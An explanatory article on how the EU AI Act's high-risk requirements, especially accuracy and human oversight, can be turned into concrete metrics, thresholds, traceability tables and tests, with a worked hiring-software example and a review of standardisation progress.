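# Turning legal text into concrete evaluation requirements for AI systems

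## What the law asks for and what an evaluator needs

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed technical duties concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses or products where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Those duties fall mainly on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 15(1) (European Commission, *Article 15* page) requires providers to design such systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Someone must then decide what those words mean for a particular system, choose tests, and justify why the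 results are good enough. This work turns legal text into evaluation requirements, which are statements specific enough that two engineers reading them separately would run much the same test and agree on whether the system passed.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting job applications as a high-risk use. An engineer at a company that sells such software cannot tell from Article 15(1) what to measure. Accuracy might mean the share of all applicants the software sorts correctly, or the share of suitable applicants it wrongly rejects, and an update can improve one figure while worsening the other. She also cannot tell which data to use. Last year's applications to a single employer are easy to get, but the software will also process applications from people in other trades and countries, and someone has to decide who in the test set counts as suitable. If the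 software rejects 4% of suitable applicants, the article does not specify whether that is an appropriate level.

The neighbouring provisions narrow the gap a little. Under Article 15(3), providers must declare the accuracy levels and the "relevant" metrics in the instructions for use, so they have to choose a metric, but they can make their own case for its relevance. In Article 15(2), the legislators ask the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which strongly suggests they knew these were missing. Article 9(8), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, comes closest to the language engineers use. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so a provider who sets the pass mark after seeing the score breaks the law. Providers must still decide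 what the pass mark should be, and the standard is again what is "appropriate". Article 9(5) requires that the risk left after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it.

### Why legislators leave it open

Much of this looseness is deliberate. The AI Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product laws since 2008, which also covers toys and lifts. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's two main parts. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 set up a system in which private bodies check products and a single accreditation body in each country supervises those private bodies. Decision No 768/2008/EC gave legislators a template for product laws, with common definitions, duties for companies and a set of assessment procedures to choose from. The Commission wanted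 checks on AI to fit within those that many products already undergo, and the common template made that possible.

In this kind of law, legislators write essential requirements, which are duties that state the result to achieve but leave the technical means open. Experts then specify the means, mainly in harmonised standards, which are European technical standards developed at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

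The arrangement works best where engineers already agree on how to measure the result. They had tested lift cables and brakes for generations before anyone wrote an essential requirement about them. AI evaluation has no comparable settled practice. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, which leaves providers to define it while the methods are still contested and changing fast. Legislators also extended the framework beyond physical safety to fundamental rights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the high-risk duties to the ethical principles in the Act's recital 27, some of which legislators made binding. Requirements derived from rights and ethical principles seldom come with units of measurement.

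Lawyers call a word like "appropriate" open-textured because people must judge case by case whether it applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't determine whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Hart thought that every general word has such borderline cases. The duties in Articles 9 to 15 are even more open-textured, because they depend on terms for which nearly every case is borderline, including "appropriate", "acceptable", "as resilient as possible" and "reasonably foreseeable".

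Legal theorists discuss this kind of drafting as a choice between rules and standards, where "standard" does not mean a technical standard. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treated the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule in advance, but they leave the content of a standard to be worked out in each case by the people who must obey it and those who judge them. Rules therefore take less work overall where similar cases recur often, and standards take less where cases are rare or varied.

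High-risk AI systems vary so much that a statutory minimum of 95% accuracy would be far too lax for some and out of reach for others, and it would soon be out of date. El Filali and Bedar similarly argue that regulators generally avoid detailed rules because evaluation depends so closely on a system's architecture, and changes so fast, that such rules would soon be obsolete. They find the same restraint in the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented test sets and metrics in its AI Risk Management Framework but does not specify how much evaluation is enough. The Food and Drug Administration judges the credibility of AI evidence relative to its context of use and sets no fixed performance threshold.

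Yet Kaplow's reasoning also supports precise rules one level below the law. Within one use, such as sorting job applications, many providers face the same question. It is wasteful for each to answer it alone, and hard on applicants if the answers differ between vendors. EU legislators expected harmonised standards to supply such rules.

### Who must do what

EU legislators sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. They banned nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images, and minimal-risk systems carry no specific requirements of this kind. Separate rules govern general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other systems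 run on. A Code of Practice helps providers of these models comply.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can avoid this classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The second is to fall under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex I relies on each product law's idea of danger, which was developed without AI in mind, and so can miss risks specific to AI.

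The requirements themselves fill Articles 9 to 15:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system, throughout its lifecycle.
- Article 10, data governance: the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, and the provider must look for harmful bias in them.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider must draw up a file that demonstrates compliance.
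- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must log events automatically while it runs.
- Article 13, information for deployers: the organisations that use the system must get instructions that let them interpret its output and use it properly.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of each and hold it.

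The provider is responsible for all seven. Deployers, importers and distributors have their own duties. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act applies to AI that comes to the EU from anywhere in the world. If AI is a safety component in a product under Annex I, Section A, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider.

### Two ways to show conformity

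Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Under the internal-control route in *Annex VI*, the provider does this alone, in three checks. It verifies that its quality management system (its standing procedures for design, testing and records) complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

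The alternative, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, uses a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The body examines the quality management system and the documentation, has access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant, and may require more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The body then carries out periodic audits.

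The conformity assessment route depends on how the AI system is used. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics follow internal control. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise they need a notified body. AI in most Annex I products goes through the assessment prescribed by the relevant product law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, question whether procedures written for other products suit the risks of AI. Vehicles and, since a 2026 amendment, machinery are outside this scheme, and the requirements are to apply to them through their own sectoral laws.

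The company with the hiring software therefore chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result itself. No outsider has to review any of this before launch. The Commission can move further Annex III uses to the notified-body route. Until it does, the check on self-serving choices comes after launch, when a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) asks for the technical documentation. The written reasons for each choice then matter as much as the score. The provider must repeat the whole procedure after any substantial modification of the system.

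### When the duties start to apply

Articles 9 to 15 do not bind anyone yet. In the original Act they were to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council then changed the timetable with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, dates its publication to 24 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. In the signed text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the dates of application are now:

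- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, the regulated products.

The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing gives the same two dates. The legislators explained in recital 40 of the amendment that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

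The duties apply to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under recital 39, a system counts as already on sale if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before then. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could stay outside Article 15 indefinitely, unless its intended users are public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation, especially for software that its maker updates every few weeks.

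Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). For an evaluator, she is largely right. The amendment extended the option of simplified documentation from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. It also added to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, under which a system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The amendment did not change the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy".

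Many sources still give the old dates. The convenient edition of the Act in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (Menaf Sedik and Christakis, 2024) predates the amendment, as does most of the research literature. Official pages can also be out of date. The Commission's page for Article 9 shows the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, but its page for Article 43 has carried a notice that the text is not yet up to date.

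### The chain from obligation to evidence

Getting from "appropriate level of accuracy" to a test report requires several decisions, and it helps to give each its own name. The example below uses the hiring software, with invented figures.

| Link | Meaning | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A single thing the law requires of a named party | The provider must design the software to reach an appropriate level of accuracy |
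| Requirement | The obligation restated for one system, in terms engineers can check | The software must seldom turn away applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview |
| Control | A process, safeguard or document whose existence and operation someone can check | A recruiter reviews a sample of rejections every week |
| Test | An empirical trial of how the system behaves under stated conditions | The software sorts 2,000 past applications that recruiters have already judged |
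| Metric | The quantity the test reports | Share of suitable applicants whom the software turns away |
| Acceptance threshold | The metric value at which the result counts as good enough | At most 5% |
| Evidence | The records that let someone else check all of this | Test report, description of the data, and the reasons for 5%, dated before the test |

Some obligations need only some of the links. A duty to keep documentation needs a control but no test, while an accuracy requirement needs a test, a metric and a threshold.

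The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, shows which checks still require judgement. Some items on its checklist are yes/no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. Others need assessment in context, including whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. A junior auditor can check the yes/no items in an afternoon. The contextual items repeat the law's open-textured terms as narrower questions. Dividing the terms this way is still useful because it lets others find the judgements and dispute them. In the table, the judgement is mostly in two cells: the requirement, where someone chose recruiters' opinions as the measure of suitability, and the 5%, where someone decided how many good candidates may lose their chance.

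El Filali and Bedar make a related distinction between risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and sets what an organisation will accept, and evaluation, which measures how often failures occur. They argue that a risk assessment stays declarative without evaluation, and that an evaluation needs a risk assessment to establish what should count as a failure. They would also keep the test suites, thresholds and grading logic as compliance evidence, as well as the final score.

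### When a test is valid for a legal duty

A test is valid for a legal duty to the extent that a pass gives good grounds to believe the provider has met that duty for this system in its intended use. Even a well-run test can produce a score that doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose the 2,000 past applications all came from warehouse jobs. The result then supports a claim about hiring for warehouses but provides very little evidence about hiring at the hospitals that also buy the software.

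A test can give the same score every time it is repeated and still produce an irrelevant result, because its metric or set-up is flawed. ROUGE, a common metric for machine-written summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so a false summary can score well, as El Filali and Bedar point out. They also describe tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, in which the instructions omit a file path that the grading program later expects, so the test measures whether the agent happens to guess the path.

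An evaluator choosing among metrics has to identify the harm the duty is meant to prevent. Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, openness to attack, and lack of transparency as the harms relevant to the high-risk requirements as a whole. Article 9 covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. In hiring, losing the chance of a job for no good reason is close to the centre of that concern. The share of suitable applicants rejected therefore bears more directly on the duty than the share of all applicants sorted correctly. When few applicants are suitable, a tool can keep the second figure high by rejecting nearly everyone.

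Even with the right metric and data, passing a test with a lenient threshold shows only that the system met the company's own number. Article 15(1) covers the system's whole lifecycle, so a test before launch is at best a forecast, which Article 9(2) requires the provider to compare later with data from actual use. The engineer also doesn't have the final say on what "appropriate" means. An authority or a court may accept every measurement in the report and still find that turning away one in twenty suitable applicants was too high an error rate.

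## Splitting the legal text into single checkable obligations

Before anyone can choose a test for the hiring software, someone has to list what Articles 9 to 15 require. The Act sets out these duties in prose rather than as a list, sometimes several to a paragraph, and mixes them with permissions, exceptions and instructions to the Commission. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system must do in a form others can check, has methods for breaking up such text. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the high-risk articles.

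### From 111 candidates to 87 requirements

They started from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148:2018, which treats a requirement as a sentence with fixed parts: a subject, a modal verb such as "shall", an action, and often a condition or constraint. They then looked for those parts in four steps.

1. Take the smallest numbered unit of the text, for example Article 9(5)(a).
2. If a unit consists of separate blocks that each carry a duty, separate them. Article 15(5) has three such blocks.
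3. Split again wherever another modal verb ("shall", "must" or "may") appears. In Article 9(6), one "shall" requires testing and another sets out what the testing has to ensure, so the paragraph becomes two requirements.
4. Give each item in a list the subject and verb of the sentence that introduces the list.

Article 14(4), on human oversight, shows why the last step matters. Point (e) on its own is a fragment about intervening in a system or stopping it. With the opening words restored, it becomes a duty to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do either, which an engineer can check.

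The four steps gave 111 candidates. Schnitzer and colleagues then removed 24 of them:

- four statements in Article 8, which only say that the articles after it apply (leaving 107)
- seven permissions, marked by "may" (leaving 100)
- six statements about the Commission, notified bodies or the Act itself (leaving 94)
- seven statements that merely introduce a list (leaving 87).

They describe the procedure as rule-based, so anyone who applies it to the same text should arrive at the same 87, but they don't report a second team trying this. Some of the exclusions also require judgement, and "shall" is not a fully reliable marker of an obligation. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, points out that in legal acts the word sometimes establishes a legal fact without obliging anyone to do anything.

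Dropping permissions makes sense when counting duties, but a provider may want to keep some of them. For example, Article 11(1) allows smaller companies to simplify their documentation. This option is left off the list because it is a permission, but it changes how much work the documentation duty involves for a hiring-software company with thirty employees.

Some of the 87 still contain several checkable requirements. Article 15(1) uses one "shall" to cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10(3) uses one to require data that are relevant, representative, complete and free of errors as far as possible. An evaluator has to split these further, by property, before looking for tests.

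### Which requirements concern the AI itself

Schnitzer and colleagues sorted the 87 obligations by the kind of work they call for. Some directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data. Others require the provider to set up or run a process, or to produce or disclose a document.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
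| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Four raters classified every requirement independently. They could add a second category, and they rated their confidence in each label, which set its weight at 0.33, 0.66 or 1. Each requirement received the category with the highest total weight. For example, one high-confidence label of "process" (1) would outweigh two low-confidence labels of "risk" (0.66 together).

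The team measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Overall kappa was 0.69, so the raters achieved 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa was highest for documents (0.73) and lowest for AI-specific risk (0.61), where one pair of raters reached only 0.46.

Those figures probably overstate the method's reliability. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows consistency, not correctness. A lawyer might classify the requirements differently. Before rating all 87 requirements, the raters had also practised on 21 of them and revised the coding rules until they agreed well enough. They found AI-specific risk, the category that matters most to a tester, the hardest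 to judge. At least one rater saw such a risk in 44 requirements, compared with 27 in the final count.

Schnitzer and colleagues used the raters' notes on those 44 to compile a list of 40 risk sources, from inaccurate data labels to automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. They call the 40 a minimum because Article 9 obliges providers to identify every known and foreseeable risk. The 27 are the natural place to start looking for tests, but some of the other 60 requirements need them too. All 18 requirements in Article 9 fall under "process", including the duties to test the system and to set metrics and thresholds beforehand.

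### Attaching controls and tests

Someone then has to decide what to check for each requirement. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) built a general catalogue for this in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They organised the Act's duties into eleven groups. Seven follow the principles in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a non-binding document by an expert group the Commission set up. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided the groups into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 checking methods.

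Each method has one label that marks it as a control or a test and another that gives its target: the data, the model, the organisation's processes, or the final product as people use it. For instance, looking for groups missing from the training data is a test of data and processes, while a chart of who is responsible for what is a control on processes. The methods come mostly from ISO standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers. Most of these sources are not binding on providers under the AI Act, so a provider with a better method can use it.

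Fifty-three items are labelled as controls and 13 as tests. This is roughly the split we would expect if most of the requirements concern processes and documents, but some of the labels are debatable. Confirming that a person can override the system is labelled as a control, although the obvious way to confirm it is to test it. The only method listed under accuracy checks calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 30% of applicants are suitable, a hiring tool that gives every applicant a 30% chance of being suitable is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

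Buscemi and colleagues tried the catalogue on a system under development with Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that monitors a vehicle's internal network and flags possible cyberattacks. They filled in entries for ten of the eleven groups. Some entries record completed work, such as trials under heavy simulated traffic and with synthetic attacks. Others are still instructions, for example to watch for changes in network traffic after a firmware update. The entries include suitable measures, such as detection rate and latency (the delay before an alert), but no pass marks, so nobody could tell from them whether the system had passed.

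Two entries provide no evidence for the duties they are listed beside. The entry for manual override is that engineers and operators can overrule the detector "during development", but Article 14(1) concerns oversight while the system is in use. The entry for fairness is that the team balanced the attack data, which may well improve detection but has little to do with discrimination against people. The legal basis is also uncertain. Buscemi and colleagues treat the software as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 apply to vehicles only through vehicle law. The case is more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to what Scania must do.

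### A traceability table for human oversight

Mismatches like these are easier to spot in a traceability table, which puts each legal provision in a row with its requirement, controls, tests and evidence. Readers can trace a legal duty to its test report and back. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the hiring software, the rows might look like this.

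| Provision | Requirement | Control | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a), understand and monitor the system | Recruiters know which applications the software handles badly and notice when it malfunctions | Instructions that list known limits; training before first use | Engineers introduce faults and count how many recruiters report them | Training records, fault-trial results |
| 14(4)(b), stay aware of automation bias | Recruiters keep judging applications for themselves | Reminder beside each recommendation; training with planted errors | Study of recruiters' decisions with and without wrong recommendations | Study plan dated before the trial, data, analysis |
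| 14(4)(c), interpret the output | Recruiters know what a score means and what it leaves out | Plain explanation beside each score | Recruiters explain 20 sample scores in their own words | Marked answers |
| 14(4)(d), disregard or reverse the output | A recruiter can reverse any rejection | Override button; written authority to use it | Testers reverse 50 rejections and check that all 50 applicants return to the pool | Test log, record of overrides in use |
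| 14(4)(e), intervene or stop | A recruiter can halt the software without losing an application | Stop button and written procedure | Testers stop it at quiet and busy times, time the halt and count lost applications | Test log |

The stop function is easy to test. The company might require the system to halt within ten seconds without losing any applications, and two testers would get the same answer. The only part that requires judgement is deciding what counts as the "safe state" that point (e) requires the system to reach. For hiring software, it could mean that undecided applications wait for a recruiter. A safe state is harder to define for an insulin pump, one of two running examples in the non-binding guide to human oversight from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025). A pump that stops delivering insulin can harm the patient, so the engineers need a doctor to help define the safe state.

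Automation bias is much harder to test, partly because it is unclear what to measure. Point (b) requires only that the people overseeing the system are able to remain aware of the bias, and a company could satisfy the literal wording with a quiz. But recruiters who can define automation bias may still accept whatever the software recommends. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A quiz score is weak evidence that oversight does this, so an evaluator would do better to study the recruiters' decisions.

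AESIA suggests combining training with a "forced error mode", in which the system makes mistakes on purpose to test how far its users trust it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which nobody knows for many decisions. Planting errors partly solves this problem because the company knows the right answer in those cases. It should plant them only in fictitious applications, since a real applicant could otherwise lose a job because of the test.

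The study needs a comparison group, because recruiters may also miss planted errors through tiredness or inexperience. One group of recruiters judges suitable applicants whom the software has wrongly marked for rejection, and a similar group judges the same applicants with no recommendation. If, to use invented figures, the first group rejects 35% of them and the second rejects 10%, the recommendation accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. The company can repeat the study with a different screen design to see whether the gap narrows.

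Even a good study by a vendor may not hold for its customers. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias appears among the deployer's staff, under the deployer's workload. The vendor's volunteers may take five minutes per application, while a customer's recruiters have thirty seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both provider and deployer accountable. Until then, a vendor would do well to run the study with recruiters at one or two customers.

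The catalogue by Buscemi and colleagues lists seven methods for Article 14. All are controls, and none addresses automation bias. The list includes informed consent and user preferences, which Article 14(4) does not mention. They are there because the group follows the ethical principle of human agency, which is broader than the article. Working from the numbered text is slower, but it makes omissions and additions easier to notice.

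### Older methods and present practice

Engineers were splitting laws into single obligations well before the AI Act. In *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (2008), Travis Breaux and Annie Antón went through the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, statement by statement and extracted who may or must do what with patient data. Their method also tracked cross-references and set priorities between conflicting rules. Nòmos, a modelling language that Alberto Siena and colleagues introduced in 2009, represents a law as a network of rights and duties between parties and links them to the goals of the software's users.

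Little of this seems to have reached everyday work on the AI Act. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners, mostly in research, consulting and IT. Fourteen practitioners considered the Act at least rather important for their organisation or projects, but only one reported internal requirements that were fully in place and monitored. Six relied on documented reviews with checklists, tables or wikis, and none collected evidence automatically. Seven spent less than ten hours a month mapping and validating legal duties of any kind, including data protection. Six would let an AI tool help with the mapping.

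Fifteen people recruited largely through the researchers' own networks cannot represent European industry. Lai and colleagues think the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act, so companies in general may well be less prepared. They also cite an earlier review of research on legal compliance in software, which found that the research was weakly validated and involved little input from industry. There is still no good evidence that companies with a careful traceability table comply better than those without one.

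### Who has to take part

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) argues that translating legal text into tests needs legal, technical and domain experts together. An engineer working alone will tend to turn "robustness" into whatever benchmark is at hand, while a lawyer will see that the benchmark misses part of Article 15 but may not know what to run instead. MARLA stands for Map, Assess, Report, Learn, Adapt, a cycle in which organisations turn duties into checks, carry them out, and pass what they learn to regulators and standards bodies. They split the text and assign the tests in the Map stage.

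Their trial with Banque Internationale à Luxembourg shows how domain experts can help decide what to test. The bank wanted to know whether its customer chatbot treated different groups equally. The project began with seven sensitive categories, such as country of origin, and the list grew to eleven after work with the bank's customer service staff. The staff also sketched more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. The tests found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot sometimes refused a request from one community as inappropriate and accepted a similar request from another.

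A second trial involved an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies write data protection assessments. No expert in data protection law was available for the testing, so the testers wrote the cases themselves and had to assume the right answers. A high score would mainly show that the agent's answers matched the testers' assumptions.

Buscemi and colleagues say that MARLA is a scaffold and prescribes no method for turning a legal concept into a metric, which is the hard part. They did not compare projects with and without it, so its benefit is unproven. The case for mixed teams rests on two trials and a fairly strong common-sense argument. For the hiring software, the table above needs a recruiter to describe what noticing a malfunction looks like on a busy day, and a lawyer to say whether a quiz would satisfy point (b).

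### Keeping the links between articles

A list of 87 separate items does not show that the articles depend on one another. Lawniczak gives the example of Article 20(1), which is just outside Articles 9 to 15. If a provider has reason to consider that a system it has sold is non-compliant, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has failed to meet another obligation.

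In a table for the hiring software, the "take corrective action" row has to point to the accuracy row because it makes no sense on its own. If data from actual use show that the software turns away 9% of suitable applicants, above the company's limit of 5%, the company probably has reason to consider the accuracy duty unmet, which triggers the Article 20 duty to take corrective action. Because that duty depends on what the company has reason to believe, the monitoring report matters legally as well as technically.

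Lawniczak also tried to write such links in formal logic, so that software could reason about them. The most studied logic of obligation produces contradictions in contrary-to-duty cases. A richer logic handled the prohibitions in Article 5 and some of those cases, but extending it to represent which party owes each duty caused new difficulties. Single sentences of the Act often combine a duty with a deadline, an exception and someone's belief, and the experiments did not cover such combinations.

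Schnitzer and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their list puts "vulnerability to cybersecurity attacks", from the general opening of Article 15, at the same level as "model poisoning", one specific attack from further down, and they leave the hierarchy to later work. They do note some links, for example that what a system must log under Article 12(2) depends partly on the risks its provider is managing under Article 9. Buscemi and colleagues instead present their division as one possible reading and allow others for different sectors and risks. That is honest, but it works against their aim of making results comparable, since reports from two vendors that split Article 14 differently will be hard to compare.

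A practical remedy is to give the traceability table a column for links between provisions, much as Breaux and Antón tracked cross-references. AESIA already supplies some entries, linking Article 14(4)(a) to the information duties in Article 13(3)(b), and Article 14(2) to risk management under Article 9. The 2026 amendment shows why the column is needed. In the text from the Council of the European Union, legislators deleted Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. Those conditions still bind the provider, and Article 10(1) now refers to them, but anyone who reruns the splitting procedure on Articles 9 to 15 alone will miss them. The count of 87 is based on the 2024 text, before this amendment.

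Links alone are not enough, because a general duty can require more than its parts. Suppose a recruiter has passed the training, understands the scores and can reverse or stop the software, but has 600 rejections to review every hour. All five rows under Article 14(4) could pass without the effective oversight that Article 14(1) requires. This is a simple case of translation loss, the part of a duty's meaning that its controls and tests miss. The general duty therefore needs its own row, with a test such as having a recruiter review applications, some with planted errors, for a full working day at a customer's normal pace.

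## Using technical standards to fill in the detail

Filling in a traceability table requires many choices, such as which faults to introduce in a trial, how many recruiters to test and what counts as a pass. Harmonised standards were supposed to settle many of these choices once for everyone. But by early December 2026, the Commission had accepted only one such standard for the AI Act, which covers the provider's quality management system. Standards for accuracy, human oversight and most other high-risk requirements existed only as drafts.

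### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the European Commission. The first request for AI, M/593, dates from May 2023, when legislators were still negotiating the Act. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, replaced it so that the standards would match the final law. M/613 lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation under Article 11 has no separate standard, so the standards for these areas have to cover it, especially the one on quality management.

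Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and they gave its secretariat to the Danish standards body. Experts join through their national standards body, and working groups write the drafts. European Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission counted seven such officials in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

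Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the text, its prefix changes from "prEN" to "EN" and it becomes a European standard. A provider can then buy and follow it, but gains no legal advantage by doing so.

That advantage depends on the Commission, which reviews the finished text against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows the standard meets the duties it covers, applies only once this reference is published.

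In its general guidance on standards, the European Commission explains the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose an authority doubts that the hiring-software company properly controls changes to its product. Without a cited standard, the company has to show that its procedures satisfy Article 17. If it follows a cited standard that covers the point, the authority has to show that they don't in order to rebut the presumption.

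The presumption of conformity also extends only to the requirements the standard covers. Under M/613, every standard needs an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A provider should read this traceability table before the rest of the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard's citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

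The only standard to have completed the process is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Its public enquiry began in late 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The word "harmonised" can mislead, because CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already used it in July, when following the standard did not yet bring a presumption of conformity.

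### Where each standard stands

Most of the other statuses below come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on standards. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the date for the logging draft, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, gives the date for human oversight. The accuracy draft appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on an EU-funded standards project's site.

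| Standard | Subject | Main article | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 | Approved 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness, part 1: logging | 12 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
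| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness, part 2: transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
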